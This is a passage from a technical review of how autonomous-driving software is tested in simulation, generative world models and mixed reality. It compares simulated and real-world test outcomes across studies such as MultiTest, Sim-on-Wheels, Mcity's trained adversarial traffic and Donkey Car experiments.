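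If the paired drives happened to have unusually light traffic, the term in brackets corrects for it. The factor β depends on how closely simulated and real results vary together. With *n* paired drives, *k* additional ones and a correlation ρ, the best choice of β reduces the variance of the estimate to

(1 − ρ² · *k*/(*k* + *n*)) · Var(*F*)/*n*.

For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. Luo and colleagues calculate that real driving alone would take 807 drives to reach the same precision. The method works even if the simulator has a constant bias, because it uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

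NVIDIA advertises a reduction in variance of up to 83% for AlpaSim. Variance here means uncertainty about an average, so the figure does not measure realism. The very high correlation may also come more from the traffic than from the images. Each simulated drive began from the log of the matching real drive, and a car in a dense queue will be close to other vehicles however well the renderer draws them. Luo and colleagues caution that the method concerns average performance and may miss rare, dangerous outcomes.

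Li Auto checks reconstructions by rerunning the driving system and comparing the simulated path with the recorded one. If the software and vehicle model are otherwise the same, a large divergence suggests that the reconstruction has introduced an error. In some tests, the vehicle follows the recorded path until shortly before the critical moment, when the driving system takes control. This keeps the images close to the original viewpoints but prevents the system from approaching the danger differently. Li Auto prefers a new version that reproduces more real driving events to one that only has a higher PSNR.

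Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, question whether closed-loop tests of end-to-end systems need images. Their method uses the previous features and a symbolic description of the next scene to predict the features that the system's perception network would produce, then feeds these predictions directly into the unchanged planning part. This saves the computation needed for rendering and avoids the errors of artificial images. But the perception network no longer processes the new scene, so a test can reveal a failure caused by glare only if the predictor has learned how glare changes the features.

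### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

CARLA handles motion and sensing separately, as the functions *f* and *g* of the closed-loop cycle. A world model can replace both with one generative network that samples the next sensor data from

*p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*),

where *o* is sensor data, *a* is the driving action and *c* contains any further instructions, such as a map or a text prompt. If the driving system brakes, the next frames should show the pedestrian approaching more slowly. The network learns this connection from recordings instead of calculating it from equations of motion.

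Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Genie 3 had learned from a large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that match the company's own sensors. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

- Driving actions change the car's route, for example to show what might have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding.
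- Scene layouts set the roads, traffic signals and positions of other road users.
- Text prompts alter the weather and time of day or describe an entirely new scene.

Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant on the road. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded, though it must infer the lidar distances because the dashcam didn't measure them. According to Waymo, the model remains realistic on new routes where splatting breaks down. The announcement includes demonstrations of this but no benchmark results, and it does not compare test results in generated scenes with those on the road.

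*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Critic, an AI system that Waymo also uses to detect undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. The Critic checks for traffic violations, unsafe manoeuvres and uncomfortable braking, so it acts as a test oracle. It can evaluate how the car drove in a generated scene, but this does not show whether the scene was physically possible.

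Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has taken a similar approach with its GAIA series. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching videos for several cameras, set in Britain, the United States or Germany. Its inputs include the car's motion, other road users, the weather and the road layout. It can also take an internal scene description from one of Wayve's driving models. This makes the generated scene easier to control, but if the driving model has missed a pedestrian, its description may omit the pedestrian, and the generated test would then leave out the object that caused the problem.

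GAIA-3 extends the series to testing. It can change a recorded scene into a dangerous one or show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that early simulated tests closely matched real driving results and that the share of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. These claims concern validity more directly than realistic videos do, but interpreting them requires the number of paired tests, the measure of agreement and the original rejection rate. Without the original rate, readers can't tell whether rejections fell from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

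NVIDIA combines reconstruction and generation. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, its Cosmos world models create variations in weather, light and rare events, and AlpaSim runs the driving system in closed loop. When Cosmos was prompted for rain, its output lost lidar returns, which is plausible, but confirming this effect would require measuring the same scene in real rain. NVIDIA also proposes using OmniDreams, its real-time world model, as the backbone of a driving system. If a developer used the same backbone for the driver and the simulator, both could share a blind spot, and the test would not reveal it.

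Generated scenes can fail in ways that a game engine normally prevents. A pedestrian who disappears behind a van may never reappear, or may reappear in a different coat. Li and colleagues list inconsistency over time and slow generation as the main obstacles to using generative video in closed loop. Waymo acknowledges that quality becomes harder to keep stable as a simulation gets longer, and has built a more efficient version for long scenes.

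Training data also bias world models, because most recordings show competent drivers who avoid collisions. A model therefore has few examples of what follows a dangerous command. If the driving system steers towards a parked car, the model may generate a near miss because that is how similar recordings ended. The system would then pass the test even though the real car would crash. Developers can add simulated crashes and reckless driving to the training data, but the model may then also learn the simulator's physics.

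### Ground truth for a scene that never happened

A simulation reconstructed from recordings keeps the street's real geometry and lighting, and testers can compare it with the recorded frames, but the recording limits where the car can go and what can happen. A generative world model can produce a tornado that was never recorded on that road, but it may also produce a spurious object or a car that stops impossibly fast. Many tests combine the two methods. In one Waymo example, the simulation begins as a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar data when the driving system does something new. Testers can compare the first seconds with the real event, but they may have no recording of the seconds that decide the outcome.

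A tester can obtain ground truth for a new viewpoint by driving the street twice. For example, the tester can reconstruct the street from a drive in the left lane, render the view from the right lane, and compare it with real frames from a second drive in the right lane. Moving traffic will differ between the drives, so this works best for the road and buildings.

When no real frame matches a new view, Li Auto uses FID to compare the new views with real driving images in general. This can reveal widespread blur but is unreliable for rare events. A correctly generated elephant may worsen the FID because it makes the scene less like ordinary traffic, and leaving the elephant out may improve the score.

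Geometry and the physical limits of motion can be used to check a generated scene even without a recording of a similar event. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall should fill 45 pixels at a distance of 20 metres and 90 pixels at 10 metres. If the camera image shows a figure 70 pixels tall while the generated lidar puts the same person at 10 metres, at least one of the two is wrong. A car that stops from 50 km/h within 5 metres would have to brake at 19 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. These checks can reject impossible scenes, but a scene that passes may still contain other errors, such as incorrect glare.

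To check a generated scene of a pedestrian in low sun, a team could record the same event staged on a track with a dummy, generate the scene without using that recording, and compare when the driving system starts to brake in each. If it brakes noticeably earlier in the generated version, that version makes the test too easy, however realistic the images look. The team can repeat this comparison for other events that are safe to stage or that its cars have already encountered.

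It cannot do so for a tornado or an elephant on a motorway. If the car drives into the generated elephant, engineers can look for the cause and check whether the same fault affects large animals or other obstacles that they can test. If the car stops, they know only that it stopped for this sequence of generated images, and they still have no measured probability that it would stop for a real elephant.

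## Putting virtual objects into real sensor data

To test how a car reacts to a pedestrian in low sun, a developer can use a real street, real sunlight and a real camera, and add only the pedestrian in software. This avoids the danger of sending a person in front of a moving car.

Software can add virtual objects to recorded sensor data or to the live data of a moving car. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used open-loop tests, inserting cars into recorded camera and lidar data to find out which ones a detector misses. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) inserted pedestrians and obstacles into the live camera images of a real car, which allows closed-loop testing in mixed reality.

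### One cycle of a mixed-reality test

A live test repeats six steps many times a second:

1. A positioning system measures where the car is and which way it points.
2. Software converts the virtual object's place on the track into a position relative to the car.
3. A renderer draws the object as the car's camera or lidar would record it from there.
4. Merging software combines the result with the latest real sensor data.
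5. The driving system receives the merged data and computes a command.
6. The real car carries out the command, and the cycle begins again from its new position.

For step 2, let the car be at (*X*, *Y*) with heading θ, and the object at (*X*ₒ, *Y*ₒ). Relative to the car, the object is at

ahead = (*X*ₒ − *X*) cos θ + (*Y*ₒ − *Y*) sin θ,

left = −(*X*ₒ − *X*) sin θ + (*Y*ₒ − *Y*) cos θ.

If the car is at (100, 50) with heading 0 and the pedestrian is at (120, 52), the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. A heading error of 1 degree moves the pedestrian 35 centimetres sideways. RTK GPS, satellite positioning with correction signals, usually locates a car to within a few centimetres, so heading error matters more for distant objects.

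Even small errors cause trouble if they change from frame to frame. At 20 frames a second, a position that jumps by 5 centimetres between frames makes a stationary object seem to move at 1 metre per second.

The renderer also has to account for the car's tilt. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the real road moves up in the camera image. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, has a focal length of 500 pixels and tilts down by 1 degree. If the renderer ignores the tilt, a virtual pedestrian drawn for 20 metres stands about 9 pixels too low against the road. The pedestrian's feet then appear to touch the road 16 metres away, although the figure is the right size for 20 metres. This error appears during hard braking, when the outcome of the test is often decided.

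### What hides what

Camera images usually call for alpha blending. The renderer gives each pixel a value α, which is 1 where the virtual object covers the pixel completely and 0 where the object is absent. With *V* for the virtual pixel and *R* for the real one, the merged pixel is

*I* = α · *V* + (1 − α) · *R*.

If a virtual figure's dark coat, with brightness 0.2, covers half a pixel and a pale wall with brightness 0.6 fills the rest, the blended pixel has brightness 0.4. Blending gives the figure a soft edge instead of a jagged outline that a network might react to.

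Blending alone would draw the pedestrian in front of everything, including a parked van that should hide them. Shen and colleagues therefore compare the virtual object's distance with the distance measured by a stereo camera, and draw the object only where it is nearer.

A stereo camera calculates distance from how far a point shifts between its two images. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 20 metres away shifts by 500 · 0.12/20 = 3 pixels. If the camera measures 2.5 pixels, it places the point 24 metres away. A van at 20 metres would then not hide a virtual pedestrian at 22 metres. The driving system could detect the pedestrian earlier than it could detect a real one, and the test would be too easy.

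For lidar data stored as a depth map, Lambertenghi and colleagues use a simpler rule in their comparison of test set-ups on a small car. At each pixel they keep the nearer of the two distances:

*z* = min(*z*ᵣₑₐₗ, *z*ᵥᵢᵣₜᵤₐₗ).

A virtual box 5 metres away replaces a wall at 8 metres but not a real obstacle at 4 metres. Pixels without an echo need separate treatment. If the sensor records them as 0, keeping the smaller distance preserves the 0 and leaves a hole in the virtual object.

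Software that adds a virtual car to a lidar point cloud must also remove the real points behind it, because a solid car would block the laser beams that produced them. Otherwise, the car would appear transparent. Gao and colleagues use ray casting, which follows each simulated beam from the sensor to the first surface it meets, and then remove the real points that the inserted car would hide.

### The cost of a tenth of a second

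All these steps take time, and the car keeps moving. At 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds misplaces an object by

15 · 0.1 = 1.5 metres

if the software draws it for the car's old position and merges it with a fresh image. A pedestrian who should be 20 metres ahead appears at 21.5 metres. Since the error is speed times delay, it shrinks as the car brakes and disappears when the car stops. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the pedestrian seems to approach 0.7 metres per second faster than the car's own speed explains. The driving system may conclude that the pedestrian is walking towards it.

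The software can instead hold back the real image until the matching drawing is ready. The pedestrian then stands in the right place on the street, but the driving system receives the whole scene 100 milliseconds late. In the low-sun example, where the car has 0.45 seconds to react, the delay takes up more than a fifth of that time. The test may then produce a false alarm, because a car that would have stopped for a real pedestrian could hit the virtual one.

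Developers can reduce both errors by predicting where the car will be 100 milliseconds later and rendering for that position. The prediction is accurate at constant speed but less accurate at the start of an emergency manoeuvre.

### Glare, shadows, echoes and reactions

Mixed reality is less reliable in low sun. Glare arises in the lens and on the windscreen, so it covers near and far objects alike, but alpha blending puts the virtual pedestrian on top of it. Suppose glare adds 0.7 to the brightness of every pixel in one part of the image, and brightness cannot exceed 1. A real coat with brightness 0.2 appears as 0.9 and the wall behind it as 1, a difference of only 0.1. If the software pastes the coat in at 0.2, the difference is 0.8. The network may easily detect a virtual pedestrian in glare that would hide a real one, so the test creates false confidence. To prevent this, the software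 would have to estimate the glare and add it to the pedestrian.

With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 10 metres long. Shen and colleagues set the sunlight according to the weather, location and time of day, and draw the shadow on the road. Darkening a virtual pedestrian who walks into the shadow of a real van is harder, because the software needs the van's shape. Reflections in windows and wet asphalt pose the same problem.

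Lidar measures the strength of each echo as well as the distance, and many detectors use both. The strength depends on the object's material and the angle at which the beam hits it, so it can't be computed from shape alone. Gao and colleagues imitate weak echoes by deleting a small share of the inserted car's points at random. On a real road, a black car loses more points than a white one because its paint returns less light. Random deletion may therefore make distant dark cars too easy to detect.

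A virtual object has to appear in the data from every sensor the driving system relies on. If a pedestrian appears in the camera image but not in the radar data, the system may dismiss the pedestrian as a camera error and drive on. The resulting crash would be caused by the test's inconsistent data.

Many virtual road users follow a script. In Sim-on-Wheels, a pedestrian starts to cross when the car reaches a trigger zone, then walks along a fixed path. A real person might stop, step back or run. The script makes the test repeatable, but it can produce a collision where a real person would have had a near miss, or the reverse.

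### Cars added to recordings

MultiTest, a tool by Gao and colleagues, starts with a camera image and the matching lidar point cloud from KITTI, a dataset of German street recordings. It picks one of 1,674 three-dimensional car models and looks for a place to put it. A segmentation network marks which lidar points belong to the road, so that the tool places cars only there. The tool then rejects any position where the new car would overlap an existing object.

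The tool places the model once, in three dimensions, and records it with a virtual camera and a virtual lidar calibrated like the real ones, so that the two sensors stay consistent. Another network adjusts the car's colours to match the surrounding image.

Gao and colleagues measured consistency between the image and the lidar data by projecting the car's lidar box into the image and comparing it with the car's image box. A score of 1 means the boxes coincide. MultiTest scored 0.82, and copying cars from other recordings scored about 0.3. They also ran two older tools together: MetaOD, which inserts objects into images, and TauLiM, which alters only lidar data. This combination scored 0.01, presumably because each tool chose its own position. A detector that combines both sensors would have received a car in the image and a different car in the point cloud.

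The test oracle is a metamorphic relation. After the insertion, the detector should find the new car and still find everything it found before. MultiTest searches for violations by inserting up to three cars one after another, with up to five attempts for each. It keeps an insertion if it raises the fitness

0.5 · *F*ₘᵢₛₛₑ𝒹 + 0.25 · *F*𝒻ₐₗₛₑ + 0.25 · *F*ₚₒₛᵢₜᵢₒₙ,

where the three terms measure missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Each missed object counts as 1 − distance/maximum distance. With a maximum of 100 metres, a car missed at 10 metres counts 0.9 and one missed at 80 metres counts 0.2.

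The experiments started from 200 recorded scenes and tested three detectors that combine camera and lidar, one that uses only lidar and one that uses only the camera. These are the average results for the four detectors that produce three-dimensional boxes. The detection score runs from 0 to 100.

| Source of the tests | Drop in detection score | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
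| TauLiM, lidar only | 2.2 | 8 | 41 |
| MultiTest, random insertion | 9.0 | 72 | 45 |
| MultiTest, guided insertion | 22.8 | 108 | 50 |

The guided search raised the number of missed objects by half compared with random insertion. All three methods produced similar numbers of false detections, so many of these errors may already have been present in the original scenes.

TauLiM's use of a single sensor only partly explains its low count. It finds the road by fitting a flat plane to the points, so it can count pavements and central reservations as road, and Gao and colleagues found its point clouds less realistic. Their own insertions also exposed failures in the lidar-only detector, whose score dropped by 26 points.

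Some of the failures MultiTest reports may be excusable. It ignores an original car only if the inserted ones hide more than 90% of it, so failing to detect a car that is 85% hidden still counts as a miss. Misses raise the fitness, which could lead the search to favour insertions that almost cover another car. With up to ten attempts per car, the tool inserted three useful cars in only 28% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the detector. Crowded streets were the hardest, so the finished tests probably contain too few of them.

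Gao and colleagues then retrained the detectors on the original training data plus a fifth of the generated tests, and tested them on the rest of the generated tests. The average score rose from 69.1 to 86.2 with guided tests and to 84.1 with random ones. Both scores were measured on inserted cars of the same kind as those in the retraining data, so they don't show that the detectors became better at finding real cars.

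An inserted car can also be a model of a real one. *CADSim* (2023) rebuilds vehicles from sensor recordings as editable 3D models, then places them in other recordings with shadows and matching lidar points. In one example, an inserted vehicle turns sharply into the recording car's lane, and in another, one crosses two lanes at once. The recording car cannot brake for either, so these scenes can test detection and prediction but not whether a crash would follow.

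### Virtual pedestrians in front of a real car

Shen and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric two-seater, on a test track. They based their scenarios on a US catalogue of common pre-crash situations and varied them to get 40 tests. They compared a modular system with an end-to-end network that had learned braking from about 400 recorded human drives. Each system controlled only the speed, while a separate controller kept the car on a planned path.

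| Scenario | Collisions, modular system | Collisions, end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the road | 0% | 33% |
| Vehicle running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian crossing in the open | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a wall | 96% | 58% |

The modular system was safer in the open but braked repeatedly for obstacles that did not exist. It failed almost every time the pedestrian came from behind a wall, partly because the wall's texture interfered with its detector. A human driver who watched the altered video on a screen in the car crashed in only 8% of the tests where the pedestrian was hidden, so most of the crashes were avoidable.

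The end-to-end network tended to brake late, which it had seldom done in tests on recordings. Shen and colleagues suspect this happened because the delays on the car differed from those in training. An open-loop test could not have shown the effect of this difference, because the recording stays the same however long the network takes to respond.

Part of that delay came from the test equipment. The end-to-end network took 388 milliseconds from camera to command, and the modular system took 455. Inserting the virtual objects accounted for 72 and 98 milliseconds of this, respectively, which lengthened the delay by 23% and 28% compared with running without insertion. Shen and colleagues report an increase of 18% to 21%, but those figures are insertion's share of the total delay.

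The modular system drove at no more than about 2 metres per second, or 7 km/h, and covered 0.9 metres in 455 milliseconds. At 50 km/h the car would cover 6.3 metres in that time, which is more than the margin in the low-sun example. The collision rates for this slow car therefore can't be applied to normal town traffic.

Sim-on-Wheels is one of the few mixed-reality systems with a published check against real objects. Shen and colleagues placed a real obstacle on the track, then replaced it with a virtual copy and repeated the drive from the same starting position. The modular system stopped without a collision both times, but its stopping points differed by 1.09 metres on average. This is a large difference, since a car moving at 2 metres per second needs only about 0.3 metres to brake. Changes in cloud and light between the drives may explain part of it.

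The verdict was the same in both cases, but the car had plenty of room. The check also included only stationary obstacles, not the crossing pedestrians that caused most of the collisions.

Another limit of Sim-on-Wheels is that it alters camera images but not lidar data, so it cannot test a car that relies on both. *SimPRIVE* (2025), a later framework for testing physical robots in virtual surroundings, points out this limit.

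### Waabi's trucks and MiRE's pedestrians

*The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how Waabi, the company behind the UniSim simulator, runs a version of its neural simulator on board its self-driving trucks. As a truck drives around a closed track, the simulator alters both the camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. At 25 metres per second, a truck travels only about 12 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. The simulator adds virtual drivers and pedestrians that react to the truck and to each other, and it can also change the lighting and build virtual roadworks.

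Preparing a test-track scene with several moving people and vehicles normally takes hours. In mixed reality, one scene can follow another while the truck keeps driving. According to Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025), Waabi had used the method for about two years and could run thousands of closed-course tests a day. A truck that drove around the clock and met a new scene every 30 seconds would complete 2,880 tests a day.

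Waabi also advertises a realism score of 99.7%, but this figure belongs to its pure simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains that the company recreates real drives in simulation, runs the same software and compares the two paths:

score = (1 − average relative distance) · 100.

This compares, case by case, how the truck drives, not how the images look. But the score depends on what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a truck that covers 500 metres could average 1.5 metres off its real path and still score 99.7%, and 1.5 metres can decide whether it hits a pedestrian. The published examples are lane changes, exits and merges, not emergencies. Waabi has published no comparable figure for mixed reality.

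*MiRE, A Mixed Reality Environment for Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) describes a system that brings real people into a virtual world, rather than virtual objects into real sensor data, because the dummies on test tracks cannot move like people. A body-tracking system transfers a real pedestrian's movements into a simulation that also contains a real car. The pedestrian can hesitate or run in response to the car, and the two can meet in a dangerous situation there without being physically near each other.

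MiRE simulates the car's surroundings, so it is closer to vehicle-in-the-loop testing than to mixed reality in the narrower sense. It offers realistic human reactions but lacks real sensor data, and Shen and colleagues consider its virtual environment far from realistic. Its developers compared it with proving-ground tests and reported realistic preliminary results.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

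Virtual vehicles also let testers choose how dangerous the traffic is. In 2023, a University of Michigan team used this to estimate a real car's crash rate from a few hundred drives. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, drove on two Michigan test tracks while a simulator supplied the other vehicles. One track was a 4-kilometre motorway loop, and the other was the streets of Mcity, an artificial town.

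Ordinary virtual traffic would rarely cause a crash, so the team trained a neural network to decide when the most threatening nearby vehicle should do something dangerous. The network learns by trial and error, but very few moments in normal driving affect whether a crash follows. The team therefore removed the moments when no manoeuvre by the other vehicles would make a difference, which eliminated 99.78% of the steps in one simulated motorway scenario.

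Traffic that attacks the car more often than real traffic would produce far too high a crash rate. The team corrected for this with importance sampling, which weights each crash by how likely the same events are in normal traffic. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of drive *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the crash rate is approximately

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *C*(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

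where *C* is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs on one normal drive in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in 10. Each crash after such a cut-in then counts as only 0.001. If 200 test drives include 20 cut-ins and 10 crashes, the estimated rate is 10 · 0.001/200, or one crash in 20,000 drives. In normal traffic, it would take about 200,000 drives to see ten crashes.

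The estimate is correct on average only if the test traffic can produce every kind of crash that normal traffic can. If the network learned never to attempt a certain manoeuvre, the test would include none of the crashes that manoeuvre causes, and no weighting could correct for their absence.

| Test | Drives needed in normal traffic | Drives needed with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 |
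| Simulation, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 |

In each row, the goal was to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The reduction is about 2,000-fold in simulation but more than 100,000-fold on the tracks. The larger reduction does not mean that the method works better with a real car, because the team used a simpler traffic model on the tracks. The full model would have required around 10,000 laps, even with trained traffic. The estimated crash rates therefore describe the Lincoln in that simplified traffic and not on public roads.

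Any error in *P* also carries over to the estimate. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the traffic model assumes, the true rate of these crashes is three times the estimate, and more test drives won't reveal the mistake.

### Objects that bypass perception

The simulator sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the Lincoln by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. Autoware's planner used these positions directly, so the car's cameras did not have to detect the vehicles. The platform could also draw the vehicles into the camera image, but the driving decisions in these tests did not depend on this rendering.

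Such a test injects objects after perception. Like a test in a simulator that skips rendering, it cannot reveal a missed or late detection. In the low-sun example, the planner would receive the pedestrian's position at once, no matter how strong the glare was.

Object injection has advantages for testing the planner. It requires no rendering, so a missing shadow or a faulty depth estimate cannot cause a false alarm. It is also an easy way to fill a track with traffic. However, it does not suit an end-to-end system that takes in only sensor data and has no place to insert a list of objects.

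*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), part of the newest work at Mcity, describes a platform that sends the car the positions and speeds of virtual road users and also blends images of them into its camera feed, so the driving system can use either. In the real-car tests reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the team bypassed perception to simplify the procedure and gave the Lincoln the exact state of every object. The report includes the altered camera images, but its results concern driving behaviour, not detection.

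Altering raw data for several sensors at once is still easier on a small scale. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) connects a simulator such as CARLA to small robots with cameras, lidar and radar. Virtual vehicles can join the physical ones, so researchers can study larger groups without building a robot for every vehicle. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their 2026 mapping study that a physical test on a scaled vehicle does not by itself show that the result transfers to a full-size car.

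A team with a platform like Mcity's could learn more by running each critical scene both ways. If the car stops when it receives the pedestrian's exact position but crashes when it must find the pedestrian in the altered image, the planner works and the problem lies in perception or in the inserted image. To find out which, the team can use one of Mcity's dummies, which ride on programmable robotic platforms, and send it along the virtual pedestrian's route at the same time of day. If the car detects the dummy and stops, the inserted image was probably at fault. If it fails again, engineers can reproduce the perception failure without a simulator.

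## The same tests run in simulation, mixed reality and the real world

Three studies ran the same tests in simulation and with a real vehicle, and reported enough detail to count how often the verdicts matched. Two used a model car and the third used a full-size car.

### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, drove a Donkey Car around a real track and a simulated copy of it. They used this set-up again in their 2023 comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests. They tested three steering networks: Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each network first drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and in reality. The researchers then altered the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects at five strengths each. This gave 285 tests across the three networks, each run once in simulation and once with the physical car. A test failed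 if the car left the track.

| | Real car passed | Real car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 (false confidence) |
| Simulated car failed | about 18 (false alarms) | about 181 |

Stocco and colleagues give the counts in the first row. The second row follows from their totals and is approximate, because they list 86 simulated passes in one place and 88 in another. About 91% of the simulated failures also occurred with the real car, but the real car failed 29% of the tests that the simulated car passed.

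Overall, the pass or fail verdicts agreed in about 85% of tests. The researchers report 58% agreement because they compared a severity score that also depends on how early in the lap the car left the track and whether it returned. The score was worse on the real car in 27% of tests and worse in simulation in 15%.

They conclude that altered images cause more failures in the real world than in simulation. Splitting the failures by type of alteration gives a more mixed result:

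| Alteration | Tests | Failures, simulated car | Failures, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The real car did worse only with blur and lighting changes. The light in the real room already varied, so the same change in brightness may have made the image less like anything in the training data. A simulator with steady light could therefore make a low-sun test too easy.

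In another 36 tests, the researchers added to every frame a fixed pattern computed to push the steering to one side. The simulated cars failed 32 of these tests and the real ones failed 22. All ten disagreements were false alarms, in which only the simulated car failed, and eight of them involved Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues suggest that such patterns work less well on real images because these are noisier and more varied.

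For all these comparisons, the researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones. This prevented the networks from failing just because the images looked unfamiliar, but it also meant that the simulated and real cars ran differently trained copies, so some of the mismatches may come from the training rather than the simulator.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to find the false passes without repeating every test. They ran each network many times on the same frame with random neurons switched off, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the steering angles. Repeating only the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have exposed 21 of the 25 real failures, compared with 12 or 13 for 42 chosen at random. Four of the 44 tests left out failed on the real car, and in all four the car left the track and did not return. The researchers estimated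 that this would save about 13 hours, but at their stated average of five minutes per test, 44 tests would take less than four hours.

### A pedestrian test repeated on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which detects obstacles in lidar data with neural networks. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a test as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the car. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre but the sides are only 0.95 metres away, so an unsafe result does not always mean a near-collision.

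Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulated tests in a detailed digital copy of the streets at GoMentum Station, a Californian test site. About 2% of the tests were unsafe. They chose seven tests and repeated each two to five times on the real streets, with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach on the track | Unsafe track runs |
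|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 1.9 and 2.2 m | 1.6 to 6.2 m | 5 of 8 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests (3 tests) | 4.1 to 5.9 m | 1.9 to 14.4 m | 1 of 10 |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5.5 and 6.0 m | 2.8 to 9.0 m | 0 of 5 |

Unsafe behaviour occurred in 62.5% of the track runs based on unsafe simulated tests, compared with 6.7% of those based on safe ones. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.009 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. However, this calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, and they were repeats of only seven tests.

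The real car also behaved inconsistently. In one test it hit the dummy on the first run but stayed 6.2 metres away on the fourth. Part of the variation probably came from the equipment, because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. If a real car fails a test half the time, a single real-world run has a 50% chance of making a correct simulated failure look like a false alarm.

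Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, the planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the sixth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for other reasons. If it did, fixing the fault found in simulation would not prevent the failure on the track, even though both tests were judged unsafe.

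Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four of the track runs, using the timing measured on the track. The largest gap between the real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, on a scale that treats a metre and a second as equal. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 1 to 4. One possible reason for the larger gap is that the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly, which may have made the simulated car turn more sharply. They conclude that the simulation was good enough to choose track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

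### Why transfer rates differ

Simulated failures were more reliable than simulated passes in the model-car study, but less reliable in the Lincoln study. These percentages also depend on how often the real car fails, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the simulators had different strengths.

Let *r* be the share of all tests that the real car fails, *s* the share of those failures that the simulator reproduces, and *a* the share of real passes that the simulator turns into false alarms. The share of simulated failures that are real is

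*sr* / (*sr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

In the model-car tests, the altered images were so harsh that *r* was 0.72. With *s* ≈ 0.88 and *a* ≈ 0.23, the formula gives 91% as the share of the simulator's reported failures that were real. Suppose the same simulator ran milder tests, of which the real car would fail only 2%, and *s* and *a* stayed the same. Only about 7% of its reported failures would be real, while 99.7% of its passes would be correct. A developer therefore cannot apply a transfer rate from one study to a different set of tests.

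Even if only a small share of simulated passes would fail in reality, those tests can make up most of the real failures. If 1 in 15 of the roughly 1,270 safe simulations of the Lincoln would have been unsafe on the track, that is about 85 dangerous tests. The 26 or so unsafe simulations would add only about 16 more. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because the researchers chose some safe tests that were close to unsafe ones. But the five runs of clearly safe tests are too few to rule it out, since five safe runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

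### Two driving systems in four set-ups

In their 2025 comparison, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same courses in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests. They again used a Donkey Car, this time with a camera and a depth sensor. Of their 311 runs, 126 tested complete driving systems, and the others measured the car's motion and the sensor data.

The study compared two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a Dave-2 network trained on almost 180,000 real camera images to stay in its lane and steer around obstacles. The modular system found obstacles without a neural network, by grouping lidar points that were close together, and then planned a path around them.

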